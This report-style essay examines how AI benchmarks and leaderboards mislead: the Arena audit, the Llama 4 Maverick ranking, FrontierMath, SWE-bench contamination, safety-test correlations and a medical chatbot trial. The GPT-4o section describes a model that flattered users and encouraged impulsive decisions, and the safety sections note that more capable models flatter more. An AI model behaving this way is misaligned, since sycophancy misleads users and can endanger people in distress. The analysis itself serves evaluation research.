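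The audit began after Cohere noticed in late 2024 that its open model Aya Expanse seemed to appear in fewer comparisons than its rivals, and asked Arena why. During those talks, Cohere learned that some developers were testing several private variants at once. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, so they had a stake in the result. But Arena did not dispute their main counts, and most of the disagreement is about what the counts mean.

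### Private testing

Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues found 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google. Meta's 27 were all active in March, just before it released its Llama 4 models. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for image understanding, for a total of 43. Reka, a small start-up, had one, and academic labs had none. Cohere had four, which the researchers entered for their own experiments.

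Singh and colleagues say that Arena had an "unstated policy" of letting a few favoured developers do this. Arena replied that any developer may test as many variants as the site has room for, and that large companies enter more because they build more. It added that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. The researchers had counted four for Cohere. Arena's figure is higher partly because it includes image models and covers a longer period.

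Arena's testing of unreleased models was public knowledge. LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, published rules in March 2024 allowing developers to receive data containing their own models' answers. A month later, the software developer Simon Willison noted that the group had documented its use of anonymous names for unreleased models. He was writing about gpt2-chatbot, an entry of unknown origin that an error message soon showed to be OpenAI's.

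But the rules don't seem to have spelled out that a developer could test many variants in parallel. In its 2025 reply, Arena promised to "explicitly state" this in a future version, which suggests that the existing rules did not. Cohere says it had never entered a private variant before it learned that others were doing so. Even though private testing was open to every developer, it favoured those who knew about it.

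It is less clear whether Arena chose which developers to tell about private testing. Singh and colleagues suspect it did, partly because no academic lab tested privately. But academic labs build far fewer models, so they would have had less reason to test several even if they had known they could.

Private testing was already common on Arena, which by late April 2025 had run more than 300 tests of unreleased models and ranked more than 400 public ones. If Arena counted each variant as one test, Meta's 43 variants made up as much as a seventh of the private tests in the site's first two years. Arena now presents private testing to its voters as a benefit because their feedback can influence which version a company releases.

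### Shares of the data

Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of visitors' requests to Arena, and Google 19.2%. They based these estimates on how many comparisons each company's models took part in. By contrast, 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, received a combined 29.7%, an average of less than 0.4% each.

Arena objected that the paper put open models at 8.8% of the data, when Arena's own statistics showed 40.9%. The figures differ mostly because the two sides counted different models as open. The low figure, 8.9% in the paper's later version, covers only models that the researchers classed as fully open-source. Adding open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%, close to Arena's number. By either side's count, proprietary models account for about 60% of the data.

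One reason for the imbalance is that Arena showed some models much more often than others. In early 2025, the most frequently shown models from Google and OpenAI each appeared in 34% of comparisons on their busiest days. The peak was 22% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka.

Arena says it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. It published the details in May 2025, under its earlier name, LMArena. A new model had a weight of five until it received 3,000 votes, then a weight of one, or three if it ranked in the top ten. If Arena was already using these weights early in the year, they don't obviously explain a tenfold gap between developers' peaks, since every new model should have started at five. Some developers may have launched no new models during the three months the researchers recorded.

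Arena adjusts its calculation for how often it shows each model, so showing a model more often doesn't necessarily bias its score. The extra votes mainly make the score more precise. But they also give the developer more requests from Arena's visitors, and a training experiment by Singh and colleagues suggests that these requests are useful for doing well on Arena. A developer that runs its own model for Arena sees every request sent to it, while a developer whose model runs on another company's computers could often ask for only a fifth of the data involving that model.

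### Retired models

Singh and colleagues found that Arena had, without announcing it, almost completely stopped showing voters 205 of the 243 models. Its official list of retired models had 47 names. A leaderboard has to retire old models because each new one needs thousands of votes and volunteers have limited patience. But readers need to know which scores come from old comparisons, especially because visitors' requests change over time.

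Arena's rules allowed it to retire a model once its developer had two newer models in the same series, or once several companies offered something better at the same price or less. The researchers found these rules hard to check, partly because Arena offers many models for free, so it's unclear which price counts. They also found that some retired models didn't meet the criteria for retirement.

Open models made up 64% of the 205 models that Arena retired without notice, and Singh and colleagues conclude that Arena retired open models disproportionately. The 64% alone doesn't prove this, because equal treatment would have produced the same figure if about 64% of all the models on the site were open. Arena didn't contest the count of 205, and it promised to mark retired models clearly.

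### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, and one of its models, Maverick, appeared in second place on Arena. The ranked model was an "experimental chat version", not the one Meta had released. Meta's announcement credited the score of 1,417 to that version, but Willison missed the phrase when he reported the ranking in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, and he had to correct himself.

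heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that outside testers had spotted the difference and that Meta said it was experimenting. On 8 April, in a statement that Willison republished, Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the company had customised this version to appeal to human voters. Arena released more than 2,000 of the comparisons and added the version that people could actually download. By 12 April that version ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

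The 30-place fall overstates the difference in quality. The Decoder points out that many models had very close scores, and that an older Qwen model ranked above some widely used Claude models. But luck is a poor explanation for a fall this large, and Arena says Meta designed the experimental version to win votes.

In this case, customers got a different model from the one voters preferred, so they could learn very little from the published rank about what they were downloading. When a developer tests several variants and releases the winner, customers at least get the preferred model.

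In January 2026, Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said that the Llama 4 results had been "fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he said the team used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was leaving to start his own company and was openly critical of Meta, but his account fits what Arena had already found. It is still unclear whether the experimental Maverick was also the best of the 27 variants Meta had tested in March.

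A few weeks after the episode, Arena replied to Singh and colleagues that it had always published results only for publicly available models. The experimental Maverick seems to have been an exception. Such a rule works only if the operator checks that the model it ranked is the publicly available one.

### Arena's rules in late 2026

Arena has tightened some of its rules since then. The table compares its May 2025 policy with the current one, which also covers AI agents.

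| | May 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Private variants per developer | Several, with no stated limit | Several, with no stated limit |
| Who sees a private variant's score | The developer | The developer |
| Warning on scores after private testing | "Provisional" until 2,000 new votes, if the developer tested more than 10 variants in parallel | "Preliminary" until there are enough new votes, however many variants the developer tested |
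| Votes needed before a public model joins the ranking | 3,000, or fewer if its position is already clear | At least 1,000 |
| Voting data open to the public | All votes behind the leaderboard, promised from July 2025 | A fraction of the data |
| Retired models | Public list, promised from June 2025 | Public list |

The new warning is an improvement because it no longer exempts developers that tested ten variants or fewer. But Arena doesn't specify how many new votes are enough, or whether the final score excludes pre-release votes, which cause the selection bias.

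Arena has also introduced a check that addresses the Maverick problem in some cases. A developer can let the public try a model on Arena, with a preliminary score on the leaderboard, up to two weeks before general release. The developer must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model, and Arena removes the score if it finds a difference.

Arena has clearly adopted in full only one of the five changes that Singh and colleagues called urgent, a public list of retired models. They also asked it to publish every private variant's score permanently and to set a strict limit on private variants, such as three at a time. Arena still lets developers withdraw private variants, but it won't pause or stop the test of a public model. It guarantees that at least 20% of comparisons will involve only public models, so up to 80% could include private variants.

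Outsiders may now be able to check less than Arena had planned. Anyone could recalculate the public ranking from the full set of votes. With only a fraction of the votes, they can test the method but can't confirm the exact order. Neither release would reveal the scores of variants that a developer chose not to publish.

The rules also affect what voters are judging. In April 2026, Arena let the developer of a public model choose its system prompt, the standing instructions the model reads before each conversation. A developer could use this to give the model a style that voters like, even if customers using the same model through other software would never see it. The current policy no longer mentions the option.

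### Arena's business

Arena became a company in April 2025 and began selling evaluations to AI labs and other businesses that September, so it now earns money from firms it ranks. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that its annualised revenue, which scales up recent sales to a full year, rose from $30 million in December to $100 million by the end of June 2026. Customers pay for what they use, so that figure could fall quickly. In October, Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

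One obvious worry is that Arena will favour its customers. In the podcast episode *The PhD students who became the judges of the AI industry*, TechCrunch asked Arena's founders whether taking money from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic is a conflict of interest. Sacra's investor note *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns* argues that even if the scoring is sound, people may stop trusting the leaderboard when the same labs pay for private tests and compete on the public board.

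Arena responds that its business would collapse if people stopped trusting it. When LMArena announced its first $100 million of funding in May 2025, it described "a business model rooted in trust". *AI Evaluations*, its announcement of the paid service, promised that LMArena would evaluate every public model by the same method, regardless of any commercial interest.

This is the reputation argument from Bolton and colleagues' model of credit ratings, and in some ways it is stronger for Arena than for a rating agency. Visitors decide who wins each comparison, so an employee can't simply assign a better grade. Arena also charges for use, so it presumably gets paid even when the results are disappointing. If it secretly favoured OpenAI, it would risk losing Google and Anthropic as customers.

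But that last safeguard doesn't work against a policy that suits all the large labs, such as unlimited private testing. Labs that can afford to test many variants have little reason to complain, and a limit of three might reduce what they spend on tests. The policy hurts small developers and readers of the free leaderboard, who bring in much less money. They also have few alternatives, since Yupp, the only other start-up that ranked models by public vote, closed in March 2026.

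Singh and colleagues' audit can't show whether payments have influenced Arena, because it ended before the paid service began. The reports on Arena's finances contain no evidence that payments changed a score. Publishing all private scores would make such influence easier to detect, but Arena's customers might not want their failures published.

### Why a few cases can't give a rate

The Maverick episode shows that a high rank can belong to a model that customers can't get, but not how often this happens. The public learns of a misleading score only if somebody notices and reports it, and people check famous models and popular benchmarks most closely.

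Suppose that developers publish 1,000 scores and four are found to be misleading. If those are the only misleading scores, the rate is 0.4%. If only one in 20 misleading scores is found, there are 80 and the rate is 8%. The four known cases don't show which rate is correct. Estimating the rate would require someone to investigate a random sample of scores, whether or not anyone had complained about them.

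Case reports are more useful for finding out how a score can mislead, because they often contain details that a large survey would miss, such as who had access to the questions or what testers thought before a launch. The disputes over FrontierMath, SWE-bench Verified and an update to GPT-4o each involve a different weakness.

### FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Earlier models had solved at most about 2%. Epoch AI had hired expert mathematicians to write the problems. In January 2025, Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions, except for a set that Epoch AI had held back.

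Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, add that the two organisations had agreed to keep the partnership secret until the o3 announcement. OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. Branford and Kraft consider the arrangement incompatible with trustworthy benchmarking and argue that such behaviour undermines the whole idea of AI evaluation.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Access gave OpenAI an opportunity to train on the answers, but doesn't prove that it did. The funding is easier to defend than the secrecy, because expert mathematicians are expensive and the companies that most want a harder test are often the ones that can pay for it. The secrecy kept readers of the December announcement from taking the relationship into account.

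Access can also help a developer that keeps its promise. The developer could learn which areas of mathematics the test emphasises and collect similar problems. It could also introduce selection bias by announcing only its best version's score.

When Epoch AI tested the publicly released o3 in April 2025, the model solved only about 10% of the problems. Cheating could explain the gap, but so could differences between the two tests. OpenAI had released a different version from the one it tested in December, the earlier model may have had much more computing time, and Epoch AI used a newer set of problems. A better test for cheating would compare one model's scores on the problems OpenAI had seen with its scores on equally hard problems OpenAI hadn't seen.

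### SWE-bench Verified

In 2024, OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, by having software developers remove faulty tasks from an older benchmark. In February 2026, the company said it would no longer report SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended that other AI developers stop too.

OpenAI re-examined 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. It found that 59.4% had faulty tests or descriptions that could cause a correct solution to fail. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required the solution to be written in a particular way, such as with a function name that wasn't in the task description. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that weren't in the description.

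OpenAI chose tasks that a model had struggled with, so these percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark. About 82 of the 138 tasks were faulty, which is 16% of all 500. The true share is probably somewhat higher, since the other 362 may include a few faulty tasks.

A model that failed these 82 tasks and solved all the others would score about 84%. To score higher, it would have to pass some tests that reject correct solutions, which it might do by luck or because it had seen the original solution during training.

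OpenAI questioned its own leading models and those from Anthropic and Google about the tasks, and each could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from the description for at least some of them. This is strong evidence of contamination, meaning that the models had already seen some of the tasks or their solutions, because a model is unlikely to guess a long and distinctive passage word for word. The test doesn't measure how many points each model gained as a result.

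OpenAI found faulty tests that make scores too low, while Yao and colleagues found false passes that make them too high. A benchmark can have both errors, and they don't necessarily cancel out for each model. OpenAI suggested SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but Yao and colleagues later found a much higher share of false passes there than on SWE-bench Verified, so it may have weaker tests even if it has less contamination.

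### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything they said. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. It said the model had also encouraged people's anger, doubts and impulsive decisions, which could be dangerous for someone in distress.

The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for excessive agreement that could confirm their concern. The company released the update because the measurements looked good, and later called this the wrong decision.

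The problem seems to have come partly from training the model on users' approval. OpenAI had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and it believed that this had weakened other training signals that limited flattery. The trial among users was one of the main checks on the training, but it was poorly suited to detecting the problem because it also favoured answers that people liked in the moment, and people often enjoy being agreed with.

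This case is evidence that experts can notice problems that measurements miss, but not that experts are generally more reliable. To judge that, we would need to know how often OpenAI's testers had felt uneasy about harmless updates and how often they had approved of bad ones. The company has since said that it will block a launch over behavioural concerns even when the measurements look good. That should prevent some mistakes, though it will probably also delay some good models.

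### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

An accurate score can also mislead readers who don't know how the tester obtained it. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test in which a model has to work out how unfamiliar environments behave. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, verified the result, but the run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, the model scored 70.3%.

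OpenAI's 100% score may matter most to a company that plans to build software around GPT-6.2 Astra, because it shows what the model can do with a suitable setup. The standard score is better for comparing models, because differences in the surrounding software matter less. On the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra came behind Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 79%, according to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026). Anyone who compared OpenAI's 100% with Anthropic's 79% would wrongly conclude that GPT-6.2 Astra did better on the standard test.

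## Reviews of benchmarks and interviews with the people who use them

The review by Bean and colleagues covers every paper that met its criteria, so it gives a broader picture of benchmarks than a few disputed scores.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

The researchers began with 46,114 papers that six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189. The AI model GPT-4o mini then screened the titles and abstracts and kept 522 papers that seemed to introduce a new benchmark. The 29 expert reviewers accepted 445 of these. In a check on 50 papers, the model kept eight of the nine that a person would have kept, so it probably missed some relevant papers.

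One main reviewer answered the questions about each paper, and a second sorted the answers into standard categories. The table gives some of the results. The last column shows how closely two reviewers agreed when they read the same paper separately. A score of 0 means they agreed no more than expected by chance, and 1 means they agreed perfectly.

| What the paper did | Share of papers | Agreement between reviewers |
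|---|---|---|
| Defined what it set out to measure | 78.2% | 0.07 |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark was valid | 53.4% | 0.31 |
| Compared results with similar benchmarks | 35.2% | 0.22 |
| Compared models with humans | 32.4% | 0.61 |
| Chose at least some tasks at random | 17.1% | 0.12 |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% | Not reported |
| Used only tasks that were easy to obtain | 12.3% | 0.12 |

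A benchmark can be misleading if its tasks were chosen because they were easy to obtain, which is known as convenience sampling. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners chose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model that does well on the exam may still fail on larger numbers. The paper's results imply that about 39% of benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, but its recommendations put the same figure at 27%.

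The lack of statistical testing matters because small leads are often due to luck, as Yang and Chen found for neighbouring ranks on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Most of these papers gave readers no margin of error for judging a lead.

Only 23 papers, about 5%, compared their benchmark scores with results from a separate and more realistic setting, such as doctors using a model at work. The review reports that 31.2% made such a comparison, but most of these are papers whose own tasks the reviewers considered realistic.

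### How far the reviewers agreed

The reviewers' agreement averaged 0.52 but varied widely between questions. They agreed almost perfectly on whether a benchmark was publicly available, but poorly on whether a paper defined what it measured. Two reviewers gave the same answer to that second question 54% of the time, less often than the roughly 66% expected if each had said "yes" at random to 78% of papers.

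Only 46 papers had two reviewers, so the true agreement could be somewhat better, but the 78.2% figure is still a rough impression at best. The review's conclusion that nearly every paper had a weakness also needs caution. The review asked so many questions that occasional reviewer mistakes would make many sound papers appear to have at least one weakness. The low rate of statistical testing is probably more trustworthy, since reviewers can easily check whether a paper reports a margin of error.

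The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without submitting them to these conferences, and everything published after 2024. Its percentages may not apply to the newer tests on developers' launch pages.

### GSM8K and the eight recommendations

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into eight recommendations and applied them to GSM8K, the set of grade-school mathematics problems.

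| Recommendation | What GSM8K's makers did | What the reviewers would add |
|---|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | Described basic arithmetic problems that test informal reasoning | Measure how much reading and logic each contribute |
| Measure only that phenomenon | Gave their own model a calculator | Build the calculator into the test, or accept an unworked expression as an answer |
| Choose representative tasks | Gave writers varied prompts and had people check the problems | Reworded versions of the questions |
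| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Wrote new problems | Nothing |
| Prepare for contamination | No specific protection | Secret questions, and a marker that makes leaked copies easy to find |
| Use statistics to compare models | Used many questions and reported the spread over several runs | Nothing |
| Analyse the errors | No analysis | A list of the kinds of mistake that models make |
| Justify the benchmark's validity | Compared its size and quality with earlier sets | An account of how these problems relate to reasoning in general |

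The reviewers conclude that GSM8K is generally a valid test of grade-school mathematics, though contamination has probably raised scores over time. GSM8K scores are weaker evidence of logical reasoning. A benchmark's makers could complete the checklist and still be wrong about what their test measures, so researchers have also looked for evidence in the scores.

### Safety tests that follow general ability

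If two tests measure the same quality, they should rank models in much the same order. Researchers usually measure this agreement as a correlation between the two rankings, which is negative if one tends to reverse the other.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides general ability. The title is their word for presenting an improvement in ability as an improvement in safety. They combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 ability benchmarks into one score, weighted to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The score captured 71% of that variation. They then correlated it with the models' results on each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always meant safer.

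| Safety benchmark | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups equally | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
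| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |

The ability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA followed general ability more closely than many ability tests did. A developer could raise its scores on both by training a larger model, without doing any work on safety. On sycophancy, however, the more able models did worse, because they flattered users more.

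Scores on tests of what a model knows seem to rise with ability more than scores on tests of how it behaves, though Ren and colleagues warn against assuming this pattern without measuring it. Consistent with this pattern, the later *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to behave dangerously, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and Arena scores.

The formula used to score a benchmark can matter as much as the questions in it. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. On the same MMLU questions, one measure of calibration had a correlation of 0.20 with accuracy, while another, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96. The Brier score combines calibration with how well a model separates right answers from wrong ones. A developer could therefore report a better Brier score for a model that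 was no better calibrated than before.

### What a high correlation can mean

Scores on a safety test and an ability test may be highly correlated for at least two reasons. Both tests may draw on a common ability, such as understanding a complicated situation, while the safety test also measures something the ability test does not. Or the safety test may be redundant because it measures only ability.

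A correlation of 0.82 leaves about a third of the variation in the safety ranking unexplained (1 − 0.82² = 0.33). If that third is luck, the safety test adds nothing to the ability tests. Researchers can check by repeating the safety test with new questions. If the same models again do better or worse than their ability scores predict, the test measures something that the ability tests miss.

*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that correlations support a test's validity only if a theory specifies which qualities should correlate. Without such a theory, a researcher can explain any result after seeing it.

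Redundant tests also distort combined rankings, because they count one quality several times. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) added four copies of a benchmark to a collection covering 354 models and recalculated the ranking. Models moved by about six places on average when every benchmark had equal weight. A method that gives less weight to similar benchmarks cut this to 0.6 places.

### Tests with the same name that disagree

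Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, excluded eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems, and grouped the rest by what each was supposed to measure.

Safety tests in the same group often disagreed, with correlations between tests of bias, or between tests of refusing harmful requests, frequently near zero or negative. Ability tests agreed too much across groups, since reasoning tests agreed with knowledge tests about as well as with each other. The results did support one prediction from theory, that models better at refusing harmful requests would also tend to refuse more harmless ones.

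Tests also ranked AI systems similarly because they used the same scoring method. Sharing a format, such as multiple choice or marking by an AI judge, predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as claiming to measure the same thing. When the researchers classified tests only by whether an AI judge marked them, claiming to measure the same thing no longer predicted similar rankings. Two AI-judged safety tests may therefore agree partly because their judges favor the same kinds of answers.

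The bias benchmark BBQ shows how a test can measure something other than what it is meant to measure. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might one that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. It is often the only bias result that developers report for recent commercial models.

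Weak agreement between bias tests doesn't prove that the tests are bad, because a model could avoid one form of bias while showing another. But in that case, a buyer can't treat a good score on one test as evidence about the rest.

Tests of AI agents have the same problem. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared 18 models on three agent-safety benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, came first on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. It came last at recognising harmless behaviour on R-Judge, where models look for danger in records of what agents did. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at harm as safe, so a model can look safe because it is incompetent.

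R-Judge's main score had a flaw of its own. A program that called every record unsafe would beat five of the 21 models tested. About 52.7% of the records really are unsafe, so the program would be right in 52.7% of its warnings and would catch every unsafe case. The benchmark combines these two rates as follows:

2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.69

The five models scored between 0.30 and 0.57, although all of them could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent.

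One result suggests that a safety test can measure more than ability. After adjusting for scores on two knowledge tests, the researchers found a correlation of 0.72 between scores on AgentHarm and on a separate test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Both tests measure willingness to help with harm, so this isn't evidence about safety in general. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from 0.17 to 0.97.

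Correlations between benchmarks can be misleading when few models are tested. Across seven models, AgentHarm scores had a correlation of −0.64 with R-Judge's measure of recognising harmless behaviour, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety. The correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. A quarter of randomly chosen groups of seven models had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

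### Separating ability from model size

Larger models tend to do better at almost everything, so size alone could make many tests agree. Kearns (2026) tested this in a master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, using data from 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks from the reasoning benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. Adjusting for size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains some of the agreement but far from all of it.

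Kearns then looked for a few hidden abilities behind the 19 scores. The standard method treats each score as a weighted sum of these abilities plus an error. It found one dominant ability, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared and tended to be higher in larger models. The thesis proposes a "structured capabilities model", which includes size explicitly:

ability = weight × log(model size) + remainder

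It also converts the scores, because gaining ten points is harder near the top of a scale than in the middle. Apart from some scaling for each task, the conversion is

converted score = log[(score − c) / (1 − score)]

where *c* is the score from pure guessing. On a test with four options, going from 50% to 60% adds 0.56 to the converted score, and going from 85% to 95% adds 1.25.

In the new model, three main abilities accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. They roughly matched simple counting and parsing, common-sense reasoning, and keeping track of many steps. Kearns concludes that the single general ability mostly reflected the size of the AI systems.

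The thesis's own results suggest that converting the scores, rather than adding size, broke up the dominant ability. When Kearns converted the scores but left size out, the split was almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%. Including size did improve the fit relative to the model's complexity.

The structured model also predicted scores on tasks left out of the analysis slightly better than its main rival, with an average error of 1.16 against 1.47. That difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). The method is a promising way to study what benchmarks have in common, but it hasn't yet established how many abilities the AI models have. The data included no safety tests.

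### Whether rankings are steadier than scores

A defender of leaderboards can accept much of this criticism and still trust their ranking of models. A score depends on how hard the questions are, so the same model might get 90% on one mathematics test and 60% on another. If the harder test lowers every model's score by a similar amount, the ranking stays the same.

The classic example is ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that its scores don't carry over reliably to other image tests, but models that do better on ImageNet also tend to do better elsewhere. Recent language benchmarks provide similar evidence. *SHELF* (2026) ranked 24 models on how well they classify texts by subject, and the rankings on two real collections had a correlation of 0.958.

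In *K-Bench* (2026), three AI judges marked 1,602 attempts at scientific tasks by nine models. They ranked the models in nearly the same order, but their average marks differed by as much as a full point. Two of the models reached 8 on the marking scale according to two judges, but none did according to the third. A buyer could use these marks to choose between models, but not to decide whether any of them was good enough.

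*RehearsalBench* (2026) tests whether models can predict the effects of changes at companies. Its ranking of 12 models had a correlation of 0.92 with their ranking on real changes, and the same five models led both. The correlation is very uncertain, with a plausible range from 0.50 to 0.92, and the evidence that the models differed at all on the real changes was fairly weak (p = 0.07).

Other studies found much less stable rankings. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) reworded test items for models that turn text into numbers so that search engines can compare meanings. On English data, the average agreement between the old and new rankings implies that about 22% of model pairs swapped places. *Position* (2025), which calls for evaluations based on a theory of capability, found that natural rewording shifted expected performance by 10 to 50 percentage points and could reorder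 models. It tested only seven small open models, so stronger models may be less sensitive.

A ranking can also be stable within one benchmark but fail to carry over to another. *BenchBrowser* (2026) compared rankings on established benchmarks with rankings on other questions intended for the same use. Smaller samples from the original benchmark usually gave a similar order, but the other questions often gave a very different one, sometimes unrelated to the original order or the reverse of it.

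Unequal preparation may explain part of this. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) found that models ranked differently on GSM8K and MathQA, another set of mathematics problems. After every model had the same kind of practice on each test, the two rankings agreed much more closely. Some models had probably done better on a test at first because they were more familiar with its type of question. This supports the idea of a common ability, but it is of little help to a buyer who will use the model without extra training.

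How well two tests agree also depends on how much the models differ in ability. Suppose each test score is ability plus luck, and two tests have a correlation of 0.8 across a wide range of models. Among models whose abilities vary only a third as much, the correlation falls to about 0.3, because luck still varies as much as before. Studies that include both tiny and very large models therefore overstate how well a ranking will hold among the few leading models that most buyers consider.

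*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, tested 15 models with three versions of its prompts. The strongest and weakest groups stayed apart, but some models in the middle moved by up to seven places. Rankings are therefore most trustworthy for separating strong models from weak ones on ability. They are not reliable for ordering models that rank close together, and there is little support for relying on them to judge safety, where tests with similar names often disagree.

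### Eight researchers who choose models

Some users already treat rankings as a rough filter. *The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026) reports interviews with eight computer science researchers (five doctoral students, two postdoctoral researchers and one master's student), recruited through the University of Waterloo in Canada and by word of mouth. According to the paper, all eight distrusted leaderboards but used them anyway.

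That summary is neater than the paper's own counts. Scepticism came up in six interviews, and the use of leaderboards as a filter in three. Five of the eight interviewees had known little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand. One who used them called a ranking "a prior to somehow limit my search space". People can be sceptical of leaderboards and still use them this way, because a ranking can be good enough for drawing up a shortlist but a poor guide to which model on it is best.

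Seven of the eight interviewees relied mainly on recommendations from other people, and one said 90% of their usage was based on recommendations. Leaderboards may still influence them indirectly, because a colleague who recommends a model may have picked it from one. Relying on recommendations can also lead to herding. For example, one researcher chose ChatGPT because it was the first model to catch on in the lab.

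All three interviewees who worked on language processing said that reviewers expected them to compare their work with the leading models. Those in human–computer interaction, systems and privacy reported no such pressure. Seven of the eight interviewees wanted leaderboards to show cost. All eight preferred voting leaderboards to fixed benchmarks, but the interviewer had shown them examples of both, so some were giving a first impression.

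Eight interviews can reveal attitudes and the reasons for them, but they can't reliably show how common those attitudes are. Even in a random sample of eight, a view that all eight held might be shared by as few as 69% of researchers, and a view that six held by as few as 40%. These eight weren't a random sample, some of them already knew the interviewer, and the interviewer analysed the transcripts alone. None was interviewed as a buyer for a company or government.

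Sadeghi and colleagues call for larger surveys and for studies that track which models people choose after seeing a leaderboard. Tracking these choices would be especially useful because people may not realise how much a ranking has influenced them.

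## Scores and expert opinion compared with results in use

A ranking helps a buyer only if the models at the top also do well at the buyer's own work. Some researchers have checked this by comparing test scores or expert forecasts with what happened when people used the models. Most of their studies are about medicine or software, where outcomes are fairly easy to measure.

### Medical advice from a chatbot

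Andrew Bean, who led the review of 445 benchmarks, also led a randomised trial of medical advice that *Nature Medicine* published in February 2026. Doctors helped write ten scenarios, from a common cold to a bleed on the brain. According to Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026), 1,298 people in Britain had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, such as seeing a doctor or calling an ambulance. Some consulted a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used their usual sources, such as a search engine or the National Health Service website. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

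| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group. On their own, the models identified a relevant condition in almost every case, but about two thirds of their users failed to name one.

The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) gives three reasons. Users often didn't know what to tell the model, small changes in wording produced very different answers, and users struggled to tell good advice from bad when a reply contained both. The researchers read about 30 of the conversations closely. One user described a stiff neck, sensitivity to light and the "worst headache ever", and the model correctly told them to go to hospital. Another user with the same symptoms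 called the headache "terrible", and the model told them to lie down in a dark room.

A buyer who planned to run the models without a human user would also have rated them too highly based on their knowledge score. Knowing whether to call an ambulance is more useful than knowing the condition, and the models alone chose the right action only slightly more than half the time.

All three models are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The participants were also acting out a written scenario, and people with real symptoms might describe them better or worse. But a model with more medical knowledge wouldn't necessarily have helped these users much, because the models already had far more of it than reached the users.

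### Developers who thought they were faster

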